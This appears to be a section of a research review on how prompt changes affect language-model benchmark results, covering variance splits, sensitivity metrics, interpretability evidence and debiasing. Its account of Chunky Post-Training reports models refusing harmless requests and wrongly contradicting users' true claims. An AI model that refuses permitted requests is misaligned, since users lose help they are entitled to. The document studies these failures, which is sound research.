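Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 altered questions under prompt A and 20 under prompt B. If the same questions fail both times, changing the prompt repairs nothing. Either the model can't solve those 20 questions under either prompt, or something is wrong with the questions or their scoring. If the failures are unrelated, about 4 of the 20 questions that fail under A will also fail under B by chance, since B fails 20% of the time. The model then solves about 96 of the 100 questions under at least one prompt, so it probably has the ability to solve most of them.

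Most real results will fall between 4 and 20, partly because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model always solves 60 of the altered questions and solves the other 40 half the time, whatever the prompt. It will fail about 20 under each prompt, and the two prompts will share about 10 failures. But two runs of prompt A would also share about 10, so changing the prompt has made no difference. A team therefore has to run each prompt at least twice and compare the overlap between prompts with the overlap between runs of the same prompt.

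### Splitting the variation

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* is the question, and *P* is the version of it, such as one with typos or one with padding:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

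The question part (the one with Var_D) is large when the model solves some questions in nearly every version and fails others in nearly every version. The version part (the one with Var_P) is large when the model solves a question in some versions and fails it in others. The paper's "brittleness score" is the version part's share of the total.

The same formula works on the made-up results, with prompts A and B in place of the versions. Accuracy is 80% in both columns, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. When the failures are the same, no question changes its result and the version part is zero. When they are unrelated, 32 of the 100 questions change, each with a variance of 0.25, so the version part is 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, or half of the total.

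Romanou and colleagues found that differences between versions of the same question accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than 25% for the commercial models, whose total variance was lower. *Brittlebench* has 15 kinds of alteration, and if failures fell at random across 15 versions of equally hard questions, this share would be about 93%, compared with 50% for two prompts. These open models must therefore have gotten many questions wrong, or right, across multiple versions.

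The version part was more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while the question part was larger on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to noise. Guessing could also explain the GPQA result, since a model that guesses will change its answers often. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Llama 3.1 8B scored only about 27% on GPQA, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

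Random variation between runs is a problem for the whole analysis, because Romanou and colleagues ran each input only once. Their appendix gives a fuller formula in which *R* stands for the run:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big]$$

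The added part, with Var_R, covers how much the results change when the model answers exactly the same text again. With one run per input, this variation is counted in the version part, so the paper describes the version part as an upper bound. The bound can be far too high. If a model always solves 60 of 100 questions and solves the other 40 half the time, the version part over 15 versions will be about 58% of the total, even if none of the alterations has any effect.

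The version part also includes failures that are completely consistent. If typos make the same 20 questions fail on every run and the other alterations do no harm, those questions still have different results in different versions. Messing uses a finer split, with one part for prompts that raise or lower scores overall and another for particular combinations of question and prompt. Only the second part would show that different questions fail under different prompts.

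*Brittlebench* varies the alteration but not the prompting method, so its split can't show whether few-shot or chain-of-thought prompts would fail on the same questions. Messing's analysis doesn't cover this either, because it requires all prompts to keep the same answer format and level of reasoning. A study of prompting methods would need to add a part for the method to the split.

### Stable accuracy and changing answers

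Accuracy can stay almost the same across prompts while many individual answers change. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* calls this "prompt multiplicity" and reports that on some tests, such as the medical test Med-HALT, more than half of responses switched between right and wrong depending on the prompt.

A longer study gives the details. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on multiple-choice questions of fact. They counted the questions on which at least two prompts led a model to different options. A change from one wrong option to another counts too, so the share of questions that switched between right and wrong may be smaller than these figures:

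| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA questions with a changed answer | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

On Med-HALT, each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a point across prompts. The two Llama models were almost equally accurate, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions.

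One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman tested for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version both first chose tetracycline, a wrong answer and a drug with known risks in pregnancy. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B chose different answers, while the Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline. Asking again with shuffled options would therefore reveal that Llama 3 8B was unsure, but it would make the Instruct version's error look more trustworthy.

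The models' errors were mostly consistent across prompts on TruthfulQA but mostly varied with the prompt on Med-HALT. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this difference to the questions, since TruthfulQA collects common misconceptions that a model could have learned from the web. But they also varied the prompts differently, shuffling the demonstrations for TruthfulQA and the answer options for Med-HALT, and shuffling the options may change a model's answers more. They counted the option with the most probable text as the model's answer, a method similar to the log-likelihood scoring that exaggerated prompt sensitivity in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

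Other tests show less change. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered four-option questions in their original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, they gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of the questions.

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested several prompt styles on medical questions and found no clear relation between consistency and accuracy. Gemma 2 was consistent but often wrong. Llama 3.2 was only moderately consistent but had the highest accuracy on most of the tests, at 49% to 65%. A study that reported only how often answers agreed would therefore make Gemma look like the safer choice.

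### Measuring change question by question

Two measures from 2024 compare a model's answers to each question before averaging, so that gains on one question can't cancel losses on another. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, look at every pair of prompts for a question and count how often one succeeds and the other fails:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i) - Y(p_j)|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *Y*(*p*ᵢ) is 1 if the model answers correctly under prompt *p*ᵢ and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of prompts. Suppose a model attempts the altered library problem under 12 prompts. If it answers 50 under six and 62 under the other six, 36 of the 66 pairs of answers disagree and *S* is 0.55. If it answers 62 under only one prompt, 11 pairs disagree and *S* is 0.17. The PromptSensiScore is the average of *S* over all questions. For the made-up results at the start, it is 0 when the same questions fail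 each time and 0.32 when the failures are unrelated.

Zhuo and colleagues regard a score below 0.1 as highly robust, but a model that is wrong under every prompt would score a perfect zero. The score also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, wanted a measure that would detect these, so their index ignores the correct answer and uses the model's probabilities:

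$$\psi = \underset{i \neq j}{\operatorname{mean}} \; \frac{\big| \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \big|}{L_j}$$

The model gives reply *y*ⱼ, which is *L*ⱼ tokens long, to prompt *x*ⱼ. The numerator compares the reply's probability under another prompt, *x*ᵢ, with its probability under *x*ⱼ. The index is the average of the fraction over every pairing of a reply with another prompt, and it is zero if the two probabilities are always equal.

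The *POSIX* index can rise even when the answer stays the same. Suppose the model answers "50", a single token, under two prompts, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other. *ProSA* would record no change, but the *POSIX* index is |log(0.6/0.9)|, or 0.41. This is an early sign that a further change to the prompt might change the answer. Zhuo and colleagues also found that models' results changed less when the models were more confident of the correct answer. However, *POSIX* requires the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models don't always provide.

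On MMLU, eight small models had *POSIX* sensitivity values between 0.8 and 1.7 when the prompt's template changed, and between 0.07 and 0.53 when the prompt contained spelling errors. For open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had more effect than templates. The ranking of models by sensitivity therefore depends on what the experimenter changes.

Both papers found that demonstrations made models steadier, and that even one helped a good deal. In *ProSA*, the first demonstration brought the largest improvement. On the science test ARC-Challenge, the models changed their results less often even though their accuracy hardly rose. *Brittlebench* found that demonstrations failed to narrow the average drop from typos. These findings are compatible because those typos were in the questions, and prompt sensitivity can fall while the robustness gap stays the same.

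### A correct answer somewhere in twenty

Repeated sampling shows whether a model that fails a question can ever solve it. Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each altered GSM-IC problem. Under chain-of-thought prompting, at least one answer was correct for 99.7% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when the model gave a single answer. The share rose from 77.5% to 99.7% under least-to-most prompting and from 29.0% to 96.5% under zero-shot chain-of-thought.

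The irrelevant sentences therefore rarely made a problem unsolvable. Most failures occurred on problems that the model could solve, but not reliably. This counts against the explanation that the model lacked the ability, although Shi and colleagues had selected problems that at least one method could solve in the original form.

However, one correct answer in 20 is a low standard. A model with a 25% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would meet it for 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, of problems, as would a model that guessed at random among four options. Guessing is much less likely to work on GSM-IC, where the answer can be any positive whole number, but a faulty solution can still reach the right number by luck.

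A user also cannot tell which of the 20 answers is correct. Under chain-of-thought, the most common answer was correct for 88.1% of the problems, so for nearly 12% the correct answer was among the 20 but lost the vote. Under zero-shot chain-of-thought, this happened for about 32%. In these cases the model gave a wrong answer more often than the correct one, or its answers were split among many.

The figures for chain-of-thought and least-to-most are totals, so they don't show whether the two methods had trouble with the same problems. A researcher could check by estimating each problem's success rate from its 20 answers under each method, then comparing the rates problem by problem. Unlike single answers, these rates would distinguish problems that a method nearly always fails from those it fails occasionally.

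### Simple tasks, repeated

A more recent test is *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers released in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). They wrote 544 prompts that they expected people to find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that have different names, a different order of clauses or a different image. The correct answer can change between versions, so the variants are perturbations only in the wider sense.

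The team ran 18 models six times on each prompt. To score a family, they estimated the chance that a model would get all four prompts right four times each, 16 correct answers in all. If *c*ⱼ is the number of correct answers to prompt *j* out of six, the score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that gets all 24 answers right scores 1. One mistake leaves one prompt with five correct answers. These form only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four, so the family's score falls to one-third.

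The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average score for whole families was 85.8%. If their mistakes fell at random, then at their average accuracy of about 97% they would get 16 answers in a row right only 60% of the time, so the mistakes must have clustered in certain prompts.

On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it failed on only some runs. The wording of each prompt was the same in every run.

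The stable failures rarely extended to a whole family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of families with any mistake had mistakes on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three on every run. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, versus an expected 77.4% if its results on the four prompts were unrelated. If it had lacked an ability that all four required, it would have tended to fail them together.

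Different models often failed the same prompt, though. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant. That variant caused 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three prompts caused 11 between them. The variant had passed a human check for ambiguity, so it may contain a detail that is particularly hard for current models, but a fault the checkers missed would produce the same pattern.

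Kelly and colleagues found that the originals and the variants were about equally hard, with differences of at most 4.5 points among the top 12 models. A study that compared only the averages would find almost no robustness gap and would miss the individual prompts that fail. The averages are close partly because the team kept only originals and variants that had each caused at least one failure.

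### More reasoning, for text and for images

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at different levels of internal reasoning. The table shows family scores at the low setting and then at the highest setting tested. The mathematical and rule-following tasks are mostly text, while the vision tasks all use images.

| Model | All tasks | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3%, 92.4% | 57.2%, 98.3% | 83.7%, 90.2% |
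| GPT-6.2 Sol | 68.7%, 86.9% | 57.2%, 96.0% | 84.3%, 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8%, 85.8% | 95.8%, 97.5% | 81.8%, 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9%, 83.4% | 91.7%, 92.5% | 75.4%, 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1%, 80.5% | 55.1%, 97.5% | 66.8%, 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5%, 73.7% | 77.7%, 83.3% | 58.3%, 62.4% |

Three of the models gained around 40 points on the mathematical and rule-following tasks from more reasoning. At the low setting, these three used fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average. Gemini 4 Neon used nearly 800 at its low setting and gained almost nothing from using more. A little reasoning may therefore be enough for simple tasks like these, and the amount of reasoning at the low setting varies widely between models.

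On vision tasks, the changes were small and went in both directions. With only 51 families, most of the changes could be due to chance. A model that misjudges where an object is in a picture can reason carefully and still get the wrong answer. Perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The gap between text and vision tasks remained at the highest settings, where the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

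Scoring errors probably explain little of this. A model from another company reviewed the failures and flagged about 3% as possibly correct. The choice of prompts matters more, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if some model had failed it during development. The scores therefore understate how reliable models are on everyday simple tasks. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the prompts were not selected for those models' own mistakes.

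The comparison with people is also limited. Individuals solved 90.8% of the original prompts without tools, below the top models' accuracy on a single try. These people attempted each prompt only once and never saw the variants, so nobody knows how they would score on 16 attempts in a row.

Every model received the prompts in one zero-shot format, without demonstrations or a general instruction. The test shows that models can be unreliable on simple tasks, but it can't show whether the same failures would occur with another prompting method. Repeating the six runs in a few-shot format would show whether each model always fails the same prompts as it did in the zero-shot format.

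## Evidence from inside the model and from further training

However many prompts a team tries, an untried one might still work. Researchers can get different evidence by examining the model's internal calculations, correcting them, or tracing a failure to particular training examples. Most of this work requires the model's weights or training data, so it relies mainly on small open models.

### How words act together

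In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (ICML, 2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues measure prompt sensitivity inside the model. They define an interaction as an effect that a group of input words has only when all of them are present. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, but neither word means that alone. This report calls such an effect a "word interaction" to distinguish it from the interaction between a robustness gap and a prompting method.

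To measure a word interaction, a program masks some of the words and records the model's log-odds of giving the correct answer, *v*. Suppose the correct answer is "beginner", and *v* is 3.0 with both words visible, 0.5 with only "green", 0.4 with only "hand" and 0.1 with neither. The word interaction is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.2, the part of the score that requires both words. For a larger group of words *S*, the program adds and subtracts the scores for every subset *S*′:

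$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

The sum of all the word interactions, plus the score with every word masked, equals the model's score exactly. Calculating every interaction takes a lot of computing, since 10 words have 1,024 subsets. Most interactions are close to zero, and the strongest 3% to 5% are enough to reproduce the model's scores closely.

Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only details of the template, such as capital letters and separators. In one example, the question is which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched the model from the correct answer to a wrong one. The word interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

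Their metric compares the strength of each word interaction under two templates, *I* and *I*′:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

This score is 0 if nothing changes, 0.67 if the strength doubles and 2 if the sign reverses. The 50 open models' average scores over the strong word interactions ranged from 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) to 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). Even the lowest average equals the score of a single word interaction whose strength changed more than fourfold. Most of the strong word interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

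These scores can make models look less stable than they are in use, because changes in different word interactions can cancel out and leave the answer unchanged. The metric also gives the maximum score to any change of sign, so a shift from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as a complete reversal.

Comparisons between models are more informative. Lower sensitivity was associated with fine-tuning on instructions or dialogue, larger size, a dense architecture and few-shot prompts. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every input, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.) The first demonstration usually brought the largest improvement, as in *ProSA*.

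All four worked mainly by stabilizing interactions among small groups of words. Interactions among large groups were the least stable to begin with and hardly improved. Part of that instability may arise because larger groups combine more scores, with four for a two-word interaction and 1,024 for a ten-word one. If a new template shifts every score by a small independent amount, the resulting error will typically be 16 times as large for the ten-word interaction.

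The pattern also held for open-ended tasks and for paraphrased prompts. It suggests that a demonstration in the prompt can have some of the same effects inside the model as further training. But the metric tracks prompt sensitivity, not robustness gaps, and demonstrations didn't reliably narrow those gaps in *Brittlebench*.

### Whether instructions and demonstrations reach the same mechanism

If a model is tested with an instruction and then with a set of demonstrations, and both prompts work through the same internal mechanism, the second test largely repeats the first. Finding a gap in both tests is then weaker evidence that the gap persists across prompting methods.

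Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for such a mechanism in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and found the important heads in three steps:

1. Run prompts that the model answers correctly, and record each head's average output.
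2. Run prompts that don't convey the task, such as demonstrations with shuffled answers.
3. Insert one head's recorded output into these runs, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

A "function vector" is the sum of the outputs of the top 20 attention heads. Adding it to the model's calculations can make the model perform the task without being told what the task is. Function vectors taken from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

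Demonstrations and instructions relied on mostly different attention heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, seven were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Even four is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, although for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use partly overlapping mechanisms, but note that their method could have missed a common one.

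Later work suggests that models use many of the same attention heads whether a prompt contains instructions or demonstrations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated each head's output into the words it most resembles. Some heads' outputs translated to words describing the task. One head's output translated to "cities" both for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries paired with their capitals. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks.

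The two results are compatible because the teams selected heads differently. Davidson's team chose the 20 heads with the largest effect on the answer. Yang's team chose heads whose output described the task. Its standard was fairly loose, requiring one suitable word among the top ten for at least 10% of the prompts. The shared heads do affect answers, but activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

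Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar division when they changed the question format. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions had almost nothing in common. Other heads represented the concept similarly in every format, but few of these were among the heads that most affected answers.

Researchers compared two kinds of vector by trying to make Llama 3.1 70B give the opposite of "salty". A function vector taken from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because it encoded the format as well as the concept. A vector taken from the format-independent attention heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever prompt format it came from.

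Yang and colleagues also found that failing prompts activated fewer of the task-describing heads than successful prompts did, and activated them less strongly. Strengthening those heads made some of the failing prompts produce the correct answer, so in these cases the model had the ability but the prompt hadn't fully brought it into use. An ambiguous demonstration could also activate heads for the wrong task. After "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where North Korea could be the missile's producer or its country, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge" when asked who produced the Bluesmobile.

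So a gap that persists under both instructions and demonstrations has passed two tests that are only partly independent. All these experiments used short tasks, nearly all with one-word answers, and none used altered questions. They also concern how a model works out which task to do, while many robustness failures probably happen later. An instruction and a demonstration to solve an arithmetic problem may activate different heads, but the same weights then process the sentence about the daughter's 12 books.

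### How typos affect the representation of facts

A perturbation can also disturb a model's internal state when there is no instruction or demonstration. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied this using probes, small classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones based on the model's internal activations. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, translation and negation, then trained and tested new probes on each altered set. Any decline in probe performance therefore can't be due to training only on clean text.

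The team scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scores on simple unaltered statements were at least 0.96, but they fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less familiar to the model. Scores fell across ten models and four datasets, though at different rates. With one kind of probe, they fell fastest for Llama 3.1 70B and hardly at all for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

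The link with familiarity had exceptions. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the scores without making the text less familiar, and negation had almost no effect on one type of probe. The decline was also at least as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. A correct answer to the original question therefore does not indicate that the model represents the fact robustly.

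The activation probes involve no prompting method, so their results are fairly direct evidence that the alterations disturb something in the model. But the probes read the model's state only at the end of the statement. The information may survive elsewhere, or the model may be able to recover it by rewriting the text first. In *Robustness of Prompting*, correcting misspelled questions in a separate step recovered accuracy, so a prompt could still help even if the model's representation is disturbed on first reading.

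### Correcting a systematic shift

If typos pushed a model's internal values up as often as down, their average effect would be zero. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that for many values it is not. They call the average change "perturbation-induced bias":

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[M(x+\delta)\big] - M(x)$$

Here *M*(*x*) is an internal value or output score for the clean input *x*, and *δ* is a random perturbation. Suppose the model answers "yes" when its score is above zero. A clean question scores 1, but typos lower the score by 1.5 on average, so the model usually answers "no". Adding 1.5 to the score would usually restore the right answer.

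Debiasing makes this kind of correction. The simple version adds one constant to a score, while the flexible version uses linear regression to estimate the correction for each input. Neither retrains the whole model. The flexible version needs clean prompts paired with altered ones, but not the correct answers.

The team tested three open models on classification tasks where perturbations had lowered accuracy. They changed the prompt's format, or added typos, markup and invisible characters to its text. These are the results of the flexible correction for one task, in percentage points. The last column follows from the other three, and a negative gap means that the model did better on altered prompts:

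| Model and alteration | Gap before | Change on clean prompts | Change on altered prompts | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, format | 20.9 | −1.9 | +16.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, format | 5.7 | −2.3 | +5.4 | −2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, format | 13.4 | −9.6 | −1.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 16.7 | −12.9 | +5.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, text | 6.1 | −9.5 | +12.6 | −16.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, text | 21.8 | −1.1 | +4.9 | 15.8 |

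With format changes, debiasing worked well for Llama and Qwen. OLMo's gap also shrank by more than half, but only because its accuracy fell more on clean prompts than on altered ones. With text changes, most of the narrowing of Llama's gap came from lower accuracy on clean prompts.

Across all tasks, the flexible correction recovered an average of 93% of the accuracy lost to format changes for Qwen, 68% for OLMo and 20% for Llama, whose results varied greatly between tasks. For text changes, the averages were between 51% and 66%. The correction reduced clean accuracy most for Llama with text changes, by 16%.

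Debiasing can fail for several reasons. If noise lowers the scores of "yes" questions and raises those of "no" questions, no single constant can correct both. Sometimes the noise happens to help, so there is nothing to correct. The result also depends on which layer of the network is corrected. On GSM8K problems, text noise lowered Qwen's score by 34 points. A correction at layer 8 recovered 69% of the loss, but one at layer 32 made the loss about 80% larger.

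When debiasing does raise accuracy on altered prompts, the model must still have had much of the information it needed, because the correction supplies no new facts. The shift is a property of the weights, but it doesn't mean the model lacks the ability. These results also don't show that only a change to the model could have helped, because the team didn't test whether prompting the model to clean up the text first would have recovered as much accuracy.

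### Failures learned from training data

Developers turn a basic language model into an assistant by training it further on many datasets, each meant to teach a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests or writing code. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models also learn accidental patterns from these datasets. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer.

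The team built a program that searches for prompts that trigger a behaviour in the wrong place. The table shows how many of the 75 prompts from each search produced a failure:

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
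| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

The program keeps the prompts that cause the most failures, so these rates don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. To check that the failures weren't flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 replies to every rewording, for a total of 90,000 replies per search. Average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly.

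An average can hide wordings that avoid the failure completely. The team also asked Haiku about 2+5=7 in 60 ways, 20 times each. It said "No" every time to 33 of them, including "Is it right that 2+5=7?", and never to 16 others, including "Is it true that 2+5=7?" For one of the 33, "Is 2+5≠7?", "No" is correct. Anyone who tried only wordings from the group of 33 would have concluded that the failure didn't depend on the prompt.

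To look for causes, Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published its training data. A second program finds training replies that resemble a faulty one, then looks for features shared by their prompts. In one mathematics dataset, for example, 23% of prompts contained the typesetting code LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. 65% of that dataset's replies used a software tool that Tülu 3 can't run. When the team added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems, the model used the tool 50% more often, made up the tool's output and got more answers wrong.

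Another robustness gap with a plausible cause in the training data involves the prompting method itself. The team rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for short answers. The model's replies became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which has different training data, hardly changed. The new style had apparently stopped Tülu 3 from working step by step. A chain-of-thought prompt might well restore this step-by-step work, but the team didn't try one.

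The team also retrained models to test whether the data caused the failures, which correlations alone can't prove. Tülu 3's data include about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. After training on these examples, the model denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the examples, or adding ones that accept true claims, made the retrained models reject fewer true claims. This is strong evidence that the data caused the failures because nothing else changed.

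Changing the prompt also reduced the same failure. When Murray and colleagues put example exchanges before the question, Tülu 3 rejected fewer true facts than it did with no examples, even when every example showed the assistant rejecting a claim. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own apps, greatly reduced the Claude models' failures but didn't eliminate them. Retraining reduced the invention failure by addressing a cause in the training data, but a longer prompt reduced the failure too.

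## What agreement across prompts does and does not show

Suppose a team gives a model altered school problems under zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts. Each time, its accuracy is about 20 points lower than on the original problems. The team could draw any of these conclusions:

- The gap appeared under every prompt they tried.
- The gap would appear under any reasonable prompt.
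- The model lacks an ability, such as telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

"The gap persists" could mean any of these claims, so it is easy to move from one to the next without the additional evidence each requires.

The team can say that the gap appeared under every prompt they tried if the alterations were sensible, the scoring was reliable and the drop was clearly above zero under each prompt. To say that the drops are equal, they also need an equivalence test.

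### Prompts that nobody tried

A claim about any reasonable prompt also covers prompts outside the experiment, so the team has to treat its own prompts as a sample. Suppose that a share *f* of all reasonable prompts would close the gap. The chance that *n* prompts drawn at random all fail to close it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the largest share that the results leave plausible, at the usual 5% level, comes from

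$$(1-f)^n = 0.05$$

For 5 prompts, the limit *f* is 45%, so almost half of all reasonable prompts could close the gap even if all five tested prompts failed to. The limit falls to 14% for 20 prompts and 5% for 60.

However, researchers usually write the few prompts that come to mind, or have a language model paraphrase one of them, rather than drawing prompts at random, so the prompts tend to resemble each other. Murray and colleagues' 60 questions about 2+5=7 included 33 to which Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered "No". Five questions drawn at random from the 60 would all be among those 33 only about 4% of the time, but five that one person wrote in a row might easily all be among them.

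The team also has to define a reasonable prompt, because the definition can decide the result. In *Robustness of Prompting*, a separate cleaning step recovered most of what GPT-4o lost to irrelevant information on algebra problems. Whether that gap appears under "any reasonable prompt" depends on whether adding a cleaning step counts as reasonable.

### What it means to lack an ability

To say that the model lacks an ability, the team needs an account of what having one involves. Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, drawing on the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". By this they mean only that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task. The background conditions include the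 prompt and how the model's words are sampled.

On this account, a single ordinary prompt that closes the gap refutes the claim that the model lacks the ability. Repeated failures make the claim more likely, but proving it would require ruling out every possible set of conditions.

However, the prompt has to close the gap without giving the model the answer or the steps to copy. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asking it for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. In the GSM-NoOp test with eight solved versions of the same question, a correct answer would also have been weak evidence, because a model could get it by copying the steps. The gap also has to close because accuracy rises on the altered questions, not because it falls on the originals.

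*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, sets a higher standard. It counts a capability as present only if a model's average performance over many questions and prompts is well above a baseline and survives small changes to either. A model that solves altered problems under just one prompt out of ten has the ability by Harding and Sharadin's definition but probably not by this one, so two researchers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the ability is missing. The paper calls an in-between capability "latent", meaning that prompting or a direct change to the model's internal state can bring it out. A capability is "absent" if the model would need training to acquire it. In the rest of this section, "missing" means absent in this sense.

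### How much five failures prove

Start at even odds that the ability is absent. Suppose that if it is present, any one prompt has a 0.3 chance of bringing it out and closing the gap. If it is absent, no prompt will. After a run of failures, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{absent}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times q} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

where *q* is the probability that a present ability would stay hidden under all the prompts. For five independent prompts, *q* is 0.7⁵, or 0.17, and the probability that the ability is absent rises from 50% to 86%. If the five prompts always succeed or fail together, the last four add nothing. Then *q* is still 0.7, and the probability reaches only 59%.

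Most sets of prompts will fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some obstacle common to all the prompts hides a present ability. If there is no such obstacle, each prompt has an even chance of bringing the ability out. Any single prompt then still has a 0.3 chance overall (0.6 × 0.5), but long runs of failures mean much less than they would if the prompts were independent:

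| Failures in a row | Independent prompts | Possible common obstacle | Prompts that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 5 | 86% | 70% | 59% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 71% | 59% |

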